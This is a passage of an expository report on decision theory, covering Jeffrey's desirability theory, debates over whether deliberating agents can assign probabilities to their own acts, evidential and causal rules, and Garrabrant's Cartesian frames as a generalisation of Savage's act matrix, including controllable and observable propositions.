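The order of desirability is the same in every column, for these six propositions and all others. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks rain more likely than sun, or whether she expects to take the umbrella. Baccelli's alternatives to Savage's probabilities needed a utility function that varied from state to state, whereas here one utility function over worlds is enough in each column.

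The agent's probability function is unique if her preferences are unbounded, meaning that every desirability function representing them is unbounded. Joyce thinks rational preferences should not be unbounded, and he doesn't mind that the probabilities are then not unique. In his view, theories that deliver unique probabilities do so by assuming an implausibly rich set of things to rank. He also thinks it was a mistake to expect beliefs to follow from desires, since a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

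This is a problem for those who want to justify the laws of probability by appeal to preferences. When the walker's preferences don't settle a comparison, she could hold beliefs about it that break those laws without violating any of Bolker's axioms. Joyce solves this by imposing conditions directly on comparative beliefs, using a 1964 theorem by the mathematician Villegas that yields a unique probability function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Bradley instead obtained uniqueness by adding "if … then" propositions to the algebra. Economists have mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory, and the encyclopedia suggests that its failure to fix unique probabilities may be one of the main reasons.

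### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

The walker's probability of 0.5 for taking the umbrella is the most disputed number in the example. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, rejects Jeffrey's theory because it assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts. Spohn takes a remark like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter" to mean that a situation in which wearing shorts would be best is unlikely to arise. He considers the remark out of place once someone is deciding whether to put them on.

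Besides arguing that act probabilities play no role in the decision, Spohn offers an argument from betting. Rabinowicz reconstructs it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and the reconstruction can be applied to the walker's figures. The walker prefers leaving the umbrella by 8 − 5.6 = 2.4. Suppose someone offers her a bet that she will take the umbrella, with the price and prize both in units of utility. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 exceeds 2.4, so she should accept the bet and take the umbrella. If it costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain of 2 is too small, so she should refuse. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases. For an ordinary event, the highest such fraction she would accept measures her probability, but here her choice depends on the net gain and not on the fraction.

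Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain to take the umbrella once she has bet on it, which is itself a prediction about her own act. In a weaker version of the argument, the offer of a bet only changes how likely she is to take the umbrella, so bets cannot measure the probability she had before. Rabinowicz accepts this but points out that the same is true of bets on what she will do next week, and few people want to deny that she has probabilities for that. The better conclusion is that bets are a poor way to measure beliefs that the bets themselves change.

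The philosopher Isaac Levi has a different argument. Suppose the walker prefers to leave the umbrella and can bet that she will. Even if the price of the bet equals the prize, she loses nothing by buying it and leaving the umbrella. If her betting rate is her probability, she must therefore be certain that she will leave it. But Levi holds that an option is not open to an agent who is certain she will not take it. Only the best act would then be open to her, so a rule to choose the best act would exclude nothing.

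Rabinowicz objects that someone willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if unsure of swerving. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that an agent who controls both the act and the bet has no such doubt, and that an agent who considers the bet alone is no longer deliberating about the act. Levi concedes that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for her options without incoherence, but considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" because she cannot use them to calculate expected values.

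That concession narrows the dispute to whether such probabilities are useful, and Rabinowicz gives some plausible examples. An agent can save time by giving little thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. Changing probabilities also explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose a man must choose between two cities and believes that Death is waiting in whichever one Death predicted he would choose. As he inclines towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is there, and the other starts to look better. His predicament is hard to describe without giving him beliefs about what he will do. Deliberation also gives an agent no reason to discard evidence she already has. If the walker knew this morning that she takes the umbrella on half of such days, she still knows it when she starts to deliberate.

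Joyce also defends act probabilities, because he thinks deliberation often needs them. They can be understood as self-fulfilling, since a person's growing confidence that she will take the umbrella is part of how she comes to take it, although it is no reason for taking it. Vavova reports that Alan Hájek goes further and concludes that deliberation welcomes prediction. The matter isn't settled. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) maintains that a person forms a view of her future whether she predicts or decides, but that she bases a decision on her reasons for acting and a prediction on evidence of what is likely.

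If Spohn is right, Jeffrey's theory could still be used in a reduced form. The only probabilities needed to calculate the desirabilities of the two acts, 5.6 and 8, are those of rain given each act. Rabinowicz suggests taking these conditional probabilities as basic and leaving the act probabilities undefined. But the walker could then no longer calculate the desirability of rain, or of the whole, since both depend on how likely she is to take the umbrella. Bolker's axioms would also need weakening, because they require her to rank those propositions.

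The gaps can be hard to maintain. Suppose that she also has a probability of 0.8 for having taken the umbrella, given rain. From a formula in Jeffrey's chapter, her odds of taking it are

P(u)/P(n) = [P(u | r) × P(r | n)] / [P(n | r) × P(r | u)] = (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1,

so her probability of taking it is 0.5 after all.

Certainty raises a separate problem. If the walker is sure she will leave the umbrella, taking it has probability zero and is left out of her ranking, so she cannot compare the two options. The same 0/0 arose for the agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Jeffrey accepted that an agent facing a choice does not give her options probabilities of 0 or 1.

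### Which propositions are acts?

For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Acts need not form the rows of a table, and they can overlap. This helps with plans that unfold over time because, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms notes, the same choice can first be a consequence of earlier acts, then an act, and then part of the state of the world.

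However, neither the algebra nor the agent's probabilities and desirabilities show which propositions the agent has the power to make true. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that picking them out "requires causal judgment". The walker's probabilities are symmetrical between umbrella and weather, so a being who controlled the weather and could only guess about the umbrella might have the same probabilities and desirabilities as she does. It would choose between rain, with a desirability of 4.8, and sun, at 8.8, whereas she chooses between the umbrella, at 5.6, and no umbrella, at 8.

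Jeffrey later proposed looking at how probabilities change during deliberation. If an agent regards A as promoting B, her probability of B given A, and of B given not-A, should stay fixed as her probability of A varies. Suppose the walker's probability of taking the umbrella rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If she thought umbrellas brought on rain, her probability of rain would stay at 0.8 given that she takes the umbrella and 0.2 given that she doesn't, so her overall probability of rain would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she doesn't think so, she should expect those conditional probabilities to change. This is a promising way to represent her causal beliefs, but it needs a set of probability functions and an account of how she moves between them, and a single ranking of propositions supplies neither.

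### Evidential and causal rules

So far the theory describes what the walker believes and wants, but she still needs a rule for choosing. In 1965 Jeffrey recommended the act with the highest desirability, which is the evidential rule. By this rule she should leave the umbrella behind, since leaving it has a desirability of 8 and taking it has 5.6.

The causal rule weights each state by its probability irrespective of the act. With rain and sun as the states, it gives

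U(umbrella) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

U(none) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

so she may do either. If having the umbrella in the rain were worth 7 instead of 6, the causal rule would favour taking it, by 5.5 to 5, while the evidential rule would still favour leaving it, by 8 to 6.4. Both rules use the same propositions, probabilities and utilities. The causal rule also needs someone to identify the states, meaning propositions outside her influence that, together with her acts, settle what she gets.

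Jeffrey's chapter works through a more serious case, based on the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1959 suggestion that a gene might incline its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but suppose a smoker believes the gene entirely explains the link. On Jeffrey's figures, the smoker's probability of cancer is 0.093 given continuing and 0.025 given quitting, and quitting is more desirable by 1.8. Yet if the smoker knew which version of the gene they had, continuing would be better by 4.2 with the bad version and by 4.96 with the good one. The bad version has a probability of 0.3, so under the causal rule continuing is better by 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.7 × 4.96, or about 4.7. Under the evidential rule, quitting is better because it would be good news about the smoker's genes, even though it could not change them.

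Jeffrey came to like a causal rule proposed by Skyrms best among the alternatives, but he also questioned whether such cases are decisions. On this view, a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis is trying to discover a choice that their genes have already determined. Joyce rejects Jeffrey's theory as a guide to choice but keeps it as the account of rational belief and desire that every rule of choice, including the causal one, has to use.

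Jeffrey also tried adding a test to the evidential rule, requiring an act to be ratifiable, which means that it would still look best to an agent who had decided on it. Skyrms makes this precise by using the causal rule with the probabilities the agent would have after deciding. If the walker decides to take the umbrella, her probability of rain becomes 0.8, and taking it has an expected utility of 5.6, against 2 for leaving it. If she decides to leave it, her probability of rain becomes 0.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of 8, against 4.4 for taking it. Both acts pass, so the test doesn't help her choose. She also could not have applied it without first deciding which propositions were her acts and which were states.

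## What is a Cartesian frame, and in what sense does it generalise Savage's matrix?

A Cartesian frame starts from what an agent can make true, information that Jeffrey's ranking of propositions does not include. It lists the agent's options and the environment's, and leaves out beliefs and desires. Scott Garrabrant developed the theory in a series of online posts in 2020, and Garrabrant and colleagues presented part of it to philosophers the following year. They wanted to study acts themselves before asking which act is best.

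### The definition

Let W be a set, usually of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function that assigns a member of W to each pair (a, e) with a in A and e in E. The set A contains the agent's options, E contains the environment's, and a · e is the world that results from a and e. In the umbrella matrix, A is {u, n}, E is {r, s}, W is {ur, us, nr, ns}, and u · r = ur.

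This definition allows A and E to be infinite, several cells to contain the same world, and W to include worlds that appear in no cell. If W also contained two worlds with snow, the umbrella matrix would still be a frame over W. But every cell must contain a world, so every agent option must be compatible with every environment option.

Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) describes the members of A as "all of the ways the agent can choose to be", although it is natural to read them as actions or outputs. The difference matters if the walker can look out of the window before she decides, because she then has four options.

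| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | us |
| **never take it** | nr | ns |
| **take it only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **take it only in sun** | nr | us |

On any given day she either takes the umbrella or leaves it, so she has two possible outputs, but she has four ways to be. Most people would treat "always take it" and "never take it" as basic and build the other two rows from them. The matrix is the same if we instead start from "take it only in rain" and "take it only in sun", and describe always taking it as following the first policy in rain and the second in sun.

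Outputs can also be hard to identify. When someone speaks, the output might be the movement of the mouth, the sound or the words. A frame avoids this question because all that matters about an option is which world it leads to in each column.

Rows have no built-in duration either, and one row could be a plan for a whole year. Savage likewise called acts "timeless".

The columns are ways the environment can be. One can think of them as moves by nature or by another person, or as the agent's hypotheses about what each of her options would lead to.

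Garrabrant and colleagues call the structure a frame because it is one of many ways to divide the world into an agent and an environment. They call it Cartesian because, within each frame, the agent is separate from the environment and chooses freely. The theory therefore keeps the separation that Demski and Garrabrant criticised in AIXI, but as one description among many.

### Translating between Savage and frames

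To turn a Savage problem into a frame, let A be the set of acts, E the set of states and W the set of consequences, and define

f · s = f(s).

The omelet table becomes a frame with three rows, two columns and six different entries.

To translate a frame back into Savage's terms, we treat the members of E as states and the members of W as consequences. Each option a determines a function from E to W that takes e to a · e. This function is the row for a, so every row is an act in Savage's sense.

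Savage's theorem and Cartesian frames differ in how many rows they require. With two columns and four worlds, there are 4 × 4 = 16 functions from columns to worlds, each of which is a possible row. Savage's theorem needs a preference ranking of all 16, but a frame can have any selection of them. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 selections, including the empty one, and the umbrella matrix is the selection that contains only "always" and "never".

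Savage did not draw full matrices either, and he had a separate symbol for the set of acts available in a given situation, so his own tables are already frames. Only his theorem requires the matrix to be full, and frames drop that requirement.

The entries differ too. In Savage's matrix they are consequences, such as being wet, which he suggested might be called "states of the person", as opposed to states of the world. In a frame they are usually whole worlds that contain the walker, her umbrella and the weather.

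Mathematically, Savage's matrix could also use whole worlds as outcomes, since his consequences can form any set. But his full set of acts includes a constant act for every consequence, so if the rainy world ur were a consequence, some act would bring it about even in sunshine. A frame can use whole worlds as outcomes because it does not require the full set of acts and so need not contain such a row.

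### Merging identical rows and columns

A frame can contain two distinct options that lead to the same world in every column. Savage counts them as a single act because they determine the same function, so translating a frame into his terms and back can lose the distinction between them.

Suppose the walker owns a red umbrella and a blue one, and the columns also specify whether a train is late. The worlds record only whether she has an umbrella and whether it rains.

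| | rain, train late | rain, train on time | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red umbrella** | ur | ur | us |
| **blue umbrella** | ur | ur | us |
| **none** | nr | nr | ns |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the first two columns. Merging each pair gives back the original umbrella matrix, which is the biextensional collapse of this frame. In general, the collapse merges options a₀ and a₁ if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e in E, and environments e₀ and e₁ if a · e₀ = a · e₁ for every a in A. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same except for the names of the rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues mostly treat equivalent frames as interchangeable, on the grounds that they offer the agent the same choices.

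Savage also merges identical rows. His theory has no corresponding rule for columns, and such a rule would have no effect there, because his matrix contains every function from states to consequences. Given any two states and any two different consequences, some function assigns one consequence to the first state and the other to the second, so two columns can be identical only if the matrix omits some functions.

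Merging columns doesn't change the expected utility of any row, provided the merged column gets the sum of the original columns' probabilities. If rain with a late train has a probability of 0.2 and rain with a punctual train 0.4, the merged column has a probability of 0.6.

Which columns are identical depends on the agent's options. If the walker could also bet on the train, the two rainy columns would give different worlds in the betting row, and she would need both. Which rows or columns are identical also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If they recorded the umbrella's colour, the red and blue rows would differ. Savage's consequences leave out whatever the person doesn't care about, so his rule tends to merge more acts than the same rule applied to detailed worlds.

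### A driver who finds a new road

Savage's theory deals with one decision problem at a time, while Cartesian frames come with maps between problems. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce these maps with the example of a driver.

The driver can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road gets her there on time with a good view if it is sunny. Clouds spoil the view, and rain spoils the view and makes her late. The highway always gets her there on time. She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. Each entry in this example is a number for how much she likes the outcome, so W is a set of numbers.

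| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Call the frame with only the top two rows C and the full frame D. A morphism from a frame C = (A, E, ·) to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and every f in F. The function g gives each option in C a counterpart in D. The function h runs the other way and gives each column of D a counterpart in C.

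In the driver's case, g maps each of the two old roads to itself, and h maps each kind of weather to itself. Suppose she chooses the seaside road and the weather in D is rainy. On the left of the equation, we translate the rain back into C and look up the seaside road there, which gives 1. On the right, we translate the seaside road into D and look it up in the rain, which also gives 1. The two sides also agree for the other five combinations of road and weather, so g and h form a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to match the country road with an option in C that leads to 6, and C contains no 6.

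The function h runs backwards because a morphism lets the agent of C act in the environment of D. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares the morphism to an interface. The agent chooses one of its own options as if it were in an environment of C, and the interface presents that choice to the environment of D as an option in D. The equation guarantees that both descriptions lead to the same world.

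A morphism from C to D also suggests that D's agent is no weaker than C's, because it can copy whatever C's agent does. Garrabrant warns that an agent can be "stronger" in two different ways. It can have more options, like the driver with the third road, or it can face fewer environments.

Two frames can have morphisms in both directions without being equivalent. Suppose the driver has only the two old roads but learns that it will not rain, and call the frame without the rain column C′. There is a morphism from C to C′ that leaves each road and each remaining kind of weather as it is. There is also a morphism from C′ to C, in which g sends both roads to the highway and h sends all three kinds of weather to "cloud". Both roads are worth 5 under cloud, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather, so both sides of the equation are always 5. Each agent therefore counts as at least as strong as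 the other, but the frames are not equivalent, because neither has duplicate rows or columns to merge and C has one more column than C′.

An agent can be stronger without being better off. A new road worth 0 in all weathers would give the driver a morphism, just as the country road does. So would news that it will not be sunny, even though this rules out her best outcome.

Some pairs of frames cannot be compared, because neither frame has a morphism to the other. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a student could have guaranteed herself an A+ by copying another student's answers, but has decided not to. Her present frame has a morphism to her earlier frame, in which she could still cheat, and one to the frame she would have if she knew that her teacher was demanding. These last two frames cannot be compared. Two large frames filled in at random will usually have no morphism between them, and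 Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for checking whether one exists.

Given a morphism from C to D and another from D to a third frame, composing their functions gives a morphism from C to the third frame. The frames over a given W therefore form a category, which is a collection of objects with maps that compose in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues use this structure to define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company.

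### Swapping the agent and the environment

The dual of a frame (A, E, ·) is the frame (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. Its matrix is the transpose of the original, with rows and columns swapped. In the dual of the umbrella matrix, the weather is the agent, with rain and sun as its options, and the walker is the environment.

Every frame has a dual, obtained by transposing its matrix. If there are at least two consequences, the dual of a full Savage matrix is never a full Savage matrix. The walker's case has two states and three consequences, so there are nine acts, and the transposed matrix has two rows and nine columns. A full matrix with nine states and three consequences would need 3⁹ = 19,683 rows, one for each function from states to consequences.

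Duality reverses morphisms, so the morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame becomes one from the dual of the three-road frame to the dual of the two-road frame. This fits the interpretation of morphisms as comparisons of strength, because the weather is in a stronger position when the driver has fewer roads.

The meaning of the symmetry is less clear. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* points out that "possible" may have a different sense on each side. "The driver could take the seaside road" means that she is free to, while "it could rain" means that she does not know whether it will. If the columns represent her uncertainty, taking the dual swaps what she can choose with what she does not know. If we added probabilities, it would swap a random choice among roads with a probability distribution over the weather. The equations are symmetrical even though the driver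 can choose the road but not the weather.

### Older versions of the same object

Garrabrant and colleagues state that Cartesian frames "are exactly Chu spaces", a structure mathematicians had already named. nLab's *Chu spaces, simple examples* explains that the simplest Chu spaces are rectangular arrays with entries from some set, usually {0, 1}. An array of 0s and 1s records which objects have which attributes. The maps between Chu spaces obey the same equation as morphisms of frames, and swapping objects and attributes gives the dual.

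Even the interpretation in terms of choices predates Garrabrant's posts by 29 years. *Games semantics for linear logic* (Lafont and Streicher, 1991) defines a game as the same triple: a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an "evaluation bracket" that combines them. The paper uses these games to interpret linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up.

In economics, Vannucci (2004), in *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces*, argued that virtually all the formats game theorists use to describe games can be presented as Chu spaces. Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, develops the idea and distinguishes a game form from a game. A game form in the strategic format consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function from combinations of strategies to outcomes. Adding each player's preferences makes it a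 game. With two players, such a form is a matrix of outcomes with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns. It contains whatever strategies the rules allow, so game theorists already had matrices with restricted rows. In these terms, a Cartesian frame is a two-player game form in which the second player is the environment.

However, Vannucci doesn't put the players on the two sides of the array. In his version each row is a complete combination of strategies, each column is an outcome, and the entry is 1 if the combination leads to the outcome and 0 if it does not. If we count the weather as a player, the driver's two-road problem looks like this:

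| | 1 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside, rain** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **seaside, cloud** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **seaside, sun** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **highway, rain** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **highway, cloud** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **highway, sun** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Merging identical rows would combine the four that lead to 5, leaving a three-by-three array that only lists the outcomes and no longer represents the driver's choice. Her Cartesian frame has no duplicate rows or columns, so collapsing it changes nothing. Garrabrant makes collapse a useful operation on decision problems by assigning the rows to the agent and the columns to the environment.

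Frame morphisms also differ from the maps that game theorists usually want, because frame morphisms ignore preferences and require the same world on both sides. Kawamori (2026), in *Category of Strategic Games and Presheaf Corresponding to Solution Concepts*, reports that there are several definitions of a category of strategic games, but no definitive one. Many of them, including Kawamori's own, require a map between games to respect the players' preferences in some way, because the aim is to learn how equilibria in one game relate to equilibria in another. Multiplying all the driver's numbers by ten would not change her preferences, so Kawamori's maps would connect the original problem to the rescaled one. There is no morphism between the two frames, because they have no entries in common.

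Garrabrant mainly adds a use for this earlier work. A frame's entries are whole worlds, and many frames over the same W can describe the same situation with the boundary between agent and environment in different places. Garrabrant and colleagues use the mathematics of Chu spaces to relate those frames to each other and to less detailed descriptions. Some of the resulting notions closely resemble ones in game theory. For instance, Vannucci describes a construction that lists the sets of outcomes a group of players can guarantee whatever the others do. Garrabrant and colleagues call such sets ensurable.

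### The matrix and the theorem

Cartesian frames generalise Savage's matrix in the usual mathematical sense. Every Savage matrix is a frame, but a frame does not require a full set of acts. Dropping that requirement allows outcomes to be whole worlds, though it is a small change from the tables that Savage and game theorists actually drew. Frames also have morphisms, which provide a way of comparing decision problems that was not available to Savage.

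Cartesian frames do not generalise Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from seven postulates about a person's preferences. A frame contains no preferences, so the postulates cannot be applied to it and no probabilities or utilities can be derived. A generalisation of the theorem would have to reach Savage's conclusion from weaker assumptions, as Gaifman and Liu did when they assumed only two constant acts.

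The driver's problem shows how much this leaves out. Because the entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome, we can see that the country road is better than the highway in all weathers. If the entries were worlds, even that would be missing. Her choice between the country road and the seaside road also depends on the forecast. With probabilities of 0.1 for rain, 0.1 for cloud and 0.8 for sun, the seaside road is worth

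0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2,

which is better than 6. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it is worth 5.4 and she should take the country road. The frame is the same in both cases.

One could attach a probability P(e) to each column and a utility u(w) to each world, and define the expected utility of an option a as the sum of P(e) × u(a · e) over the columns. This is Savage's formula, except that the probabilities are assumed instead of derived from preferences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work how probabilities over environments would interact with the rest of their theory, and they expect utilities to be easier to add.

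## What happens to Savage's rule that every function from states to consequences is an act?

A frame may leave out any of the rows that Savage requires. The remaining rows determine what the agent can bring about and what it can make its choices depend on. Garrabrant defines both abilities from the matrix alone. These definitions let us work out what an agent would be like if it could choose any of Savage's acts.

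### Control and observation

A proposition Q is ensurable if some row lies wholly inside Q, and preventable if some row lies wholly outside Q. It is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

The definition of observation also concerns which rows the frame contains:

*Q is observable if, for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option c that leads to the same world as a in every column where c makes Q true, and to the same world as b in every other column.*

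In other words, she also has the option "a if Q holds, otherwise b".

Let C1 be the umbrella matrix, and let C2 be the frame of a walker who looks out of the window first. C2 adds the rows "take it only in rain" and "take it only in sun", for a total of four.

| | C1 (no forecast) | C2 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| **she has an umbrella** {ur, us} | controllable | controllable |
| **she has one exactly when it rains** {ur, ns} | none of these | controllable |
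| **she gets wet** {nr} | preventable only | preventable only |
| **it rains** {ur, nr} | none of these | observable |

In both frames the walker can prevent getting wet by taking the umbrella, but she cannot ensure getting wet, because the sun may shine. Rain is not observable in C1, because "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it" is not one of her two options. C2 has that option and its opposite, "leave the umbrella if it rains, otherwise take it".

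Of the sixteen propositions about the four worlds, C1 has two that are controllable and two that are observable, and C2 has four of each. The observable propositions in C1 are the one true in every world and the one true in none, which every agent can observe.

Extra options never reduce what an agent can control, but they can reduce what she can observe. Suppose the walker's only option is to take the umbrella. She can observe every proposition Q, because the policy "take it if Q holds, otherwise take it" is the same as taking it. If she gains the option of leaving it, her frame becomes C1 and she can no longer observe the rain.

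### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

In any frame with at least one column, no proposition is both controllable and observable. Suppose Q were both, and take any column e. Because Q is controllable, some row a lies wholly outside Q and some row b lies wholly inside it. Because Q is observable, there is also a row c for "a if Q holds, otherwise b". If c's entry in column e is in Q, it must equal a's entry there, which is outside Q, and if it is outside Q, it must equal b's entry, which is in Q. Both cases are contradictions.

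1. If it is in Q, it must equal the entry of a, which is outside Q.
2. If it is outside Q, it must equal the entry of b, which is in Q.

Row c would have to make Q false if Q was true and true if Q was false. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such Q.

The same reasoning shows that if Q is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside Q. A mixed column would contain the entries for a and b that lead to the contradiction. In the student's repaired table, the column "I would pass only if I studied" is mixed, since she passes in one row and fails in the other. She therefore cannot decide whether to study by first observing whether she passes. Adding more options would not help, because the column would still be mixed.

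It also follows that an agent can ensure an observable proposition Q only if Q is true in every cell. A row that ensures Q has a Q-world in every column, and no column contains both Q-worlds and non-Q-worlds, so every entry is a Q-world.

Unmixed columns are not enough for observation. In C1 each column settles whether it rains, but the walker's choice cannot depend on this. Garrabrant's *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) explains that if Q is observable, the agent can be split into two agents, one choosing for the columns where Q is true and the other for the columns where it is false. In C2, one agent chooses between ur and nr and the other between us and ns, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, one for each row. C1 has rows for only two of them.

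### Splicing as observation

Savage makes new acts by splicing old ones, which Gaifman and Liu also call "cut-and-paste". Garrabrant's test for observation looks very similar, and the two are equivalent when worlds record the state. This report derives that equivalence from the two definitions.

Let S be the set of states, X the set of consequences, and A any set of functions from S to X. Let each world record both a consequence and a state, so that W is the set of pairs (x, s), and

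f · s = (f(s), s).

An event T corresponds to the proposition that the state is in T, which is the set of pairs (x, s) with s in T. Given two acts f and g, which act h counts as "f if T holds, otherwise g"?

1. The world h · s is (h(s), s), so T holds there exactly when s is in T, whichever act h is.
2. For every s in T, the definition requires (h(s), s) = (f(s), s), so h(s) = f(s).
3. For every s outside T, it requires (h(s), s) = (g(s), s), so h(s) = g(s).

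Only the spliced act "f on T, g elsewhere" fits, so T is observable exactly when A contains that act for every f and g in A.

Savage's full set of acts contains every function, so it contains every splice. An agent with all of these acts could make her choice depend on any event about the state. The sure-thing principle compares acts spliced on T, so an agent is sure to have all the acts it compares only if T is observable. In C1 it doesn't constrain the walker's preferences, because she has no act that splices her two acts on rain. In C2 it requires her to prefer "always" to "only in sun" exactly when she prefers "only in rain" to "never".

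Observation alone does not produce Savage's full set, since an agent with a single act can observe every event. With finitely many states, A contains every function exactly when two conditions hold:

- every event is observable;
- in every state, each consequence results from some act in A.

The set of all functions from states to consequences meets both conditions. Conversely, any set of acts that meets both contains every such function k, because for each state s some act yields k(s) there, and splicing these acts together one state at a time produces k.

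The walker's nine acts show the difference between the two conditions. Observing whether it is raining lets her perform four of them instead of two. The other five fail the second condition, because observation would not make her dry and free in the rain or wet in the sun.

Gaifman and Liu relax the second condition by assuming only two constant acts, but they keep free splicing, which is the easier part of Savage's rule to accept. The walker in C1 has no forecast, but she can imagine having one and rank what she would do with it. The comparison is useful because it gives the value of a forecast. Her best act is worth 7 with a forecast and 5 without, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2 units of utility to get one.

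Savage requires an agent only to rank acts, whereas the rows of a frame are usually options the agent has. *Great Expectations. Part I* includes every function as an act because one can ask a decision maker to compare any two of them. A frame whose rows are all the ranked acts therefore describes a much more capable agent than the person who ranked them.

### When finding out has a cost

A spliced act must match each of its parts exactly, so whether an agent has it can depend on how much detail the worlds record. Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) illustrates this with an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses energy and makes the AI hot. It has six options:

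- work out the answer and give it correctly;
- work out the answer and give the wrong one;
- say "prime" without thinking;
- say "not prime" without thinking;
- say "prime" while wasting enough energy to get hot;
- say "not prime" while wasting enough energy to get hot.

If the worlds record only whether the number is prime and whether the answer is accurate, the AI can observe whether the number is prime. It can't if they also record whether the AI gets hot, because it would then need an option that answers "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers, without getting hot in either case. The AI has no such option, since it can't answer correctly in both cases without getting hot.

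Savage's omelet has the same feature. "Break the egg into the bowl if it is good, otherwise throw it away" would give a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is not, with no saucer to wash. The cook can get those omelets in both cases only by breaking the egg into the saucer, which he then has to wash. So he cannot observe, in the Cartesian-frame sense, whether the egg is good, even though he can find out by using the saucer.

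If the worlds in the table leave out the saucer, breaking the egg into it gives the missing splice. The cook still lacks one combination, which is to waste the egg if it is good and let it ruin the omelet if it is rotten. He could do this using the saucer, but Savage does not list it as an act. If we add it as a fourth row, whether the egg is good becomes observable, provided the worlds still leave out the saucer.

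Leaving out the saucer is a coarsening, a function from W to a smaller set V that maps detailed worlds to less detailed ones. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows that a proposition expressible in both descriptions is controllable in one exactly when it is controllable in the other. Observability carries over only from the detailed description to the coarse one. Savage's full set avoids this problem by including the free splice at every level of detail, so the agent has to rank acts that use information it has done nothing to obtain.

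### The clash with constant acts

Savage uses constant acts to rank consequences and bets to rank events by likelihood. As *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) points out, a bet is a splice of two constant acts, so the method needs both constant acts and splicing.

In a frame these two requirements conflict. Suppose some row contains the same world w in every column, and Q is observable. If w is in Q, the row ensures Q, and because Q is also observable, Q is true in every cell. If w is not in Q, the same argument applied to not-Q shows that Q is false in every cell. A single constant row therefore prevents the agent from observing anything that could turn out either way. The driver's highway was such a row, because the worlds in that frame are only numbers and the highway led to 5 in all weathers. She therefore cannot observe anything of interest in that frame.

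How this affects Savage's acts depends on what the worlds include. If they include the state, the world (x, s) appears only in column s. With two or more states, no row can then have the same world in every column, so there are no constant acts. The function that makes the walker dry and free in every state may still be a row, but it leads to two worlds, one rainy and one sunny. This is the case in C2, where rain is observable and each of the four rows contains two different worlds.

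Savage's omelet table also has this property, although its consequences don't record the state explicitly. Each of the six consequences appears in only one column, so it reveals whether the egg was good. According to Gaifman and Liu, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn noticed in 1970 that such tables leave Savage without the constant acts he needs. Fishburn knew of no axiomatic system that avoided assuming that every state allows the same consequences, and he left the question open.

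Suppose that the worlds are just consequences and every function is an act. Let K be any set that contains some consequences but not all of them. The constant act for a consequence in K ensures K, and the constant act for a consequence outside K prevents K. So every such K is controllable and, by the disjointness theorem, not observable.

Coarsening C2 so that its worlds record only "umbrella" or "none" gives an example:

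| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | umbrella | umbrella |
| **never take it** | none | none |
| **take it only in rain** | umbrella | none |
| **take it only in sun** | none | umbrella |

This is a full Savage matrix, with all four functions from two states to two consequences. The first two rows are now constant acts. Whether the walker has an umbrella is controllable, as it was before the coarsening, and only the two trivial propositions are observable. She still has her forecast, and her policies still depend on the weather, but "it rains" is no longer a proposition about these worlds, because both "umbrella" and "none" can occur in either weather.

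Savage can have both events and constant acts because he describes states and consequences separately. His events are sets of states, while a constant act gives the same consequence in every state. This works as long as consequences can be described without specifying the state, which the picnic example showed is not always possible. It cannot work if outcomes are whole worlds, because a world includes the state, such as the weather.

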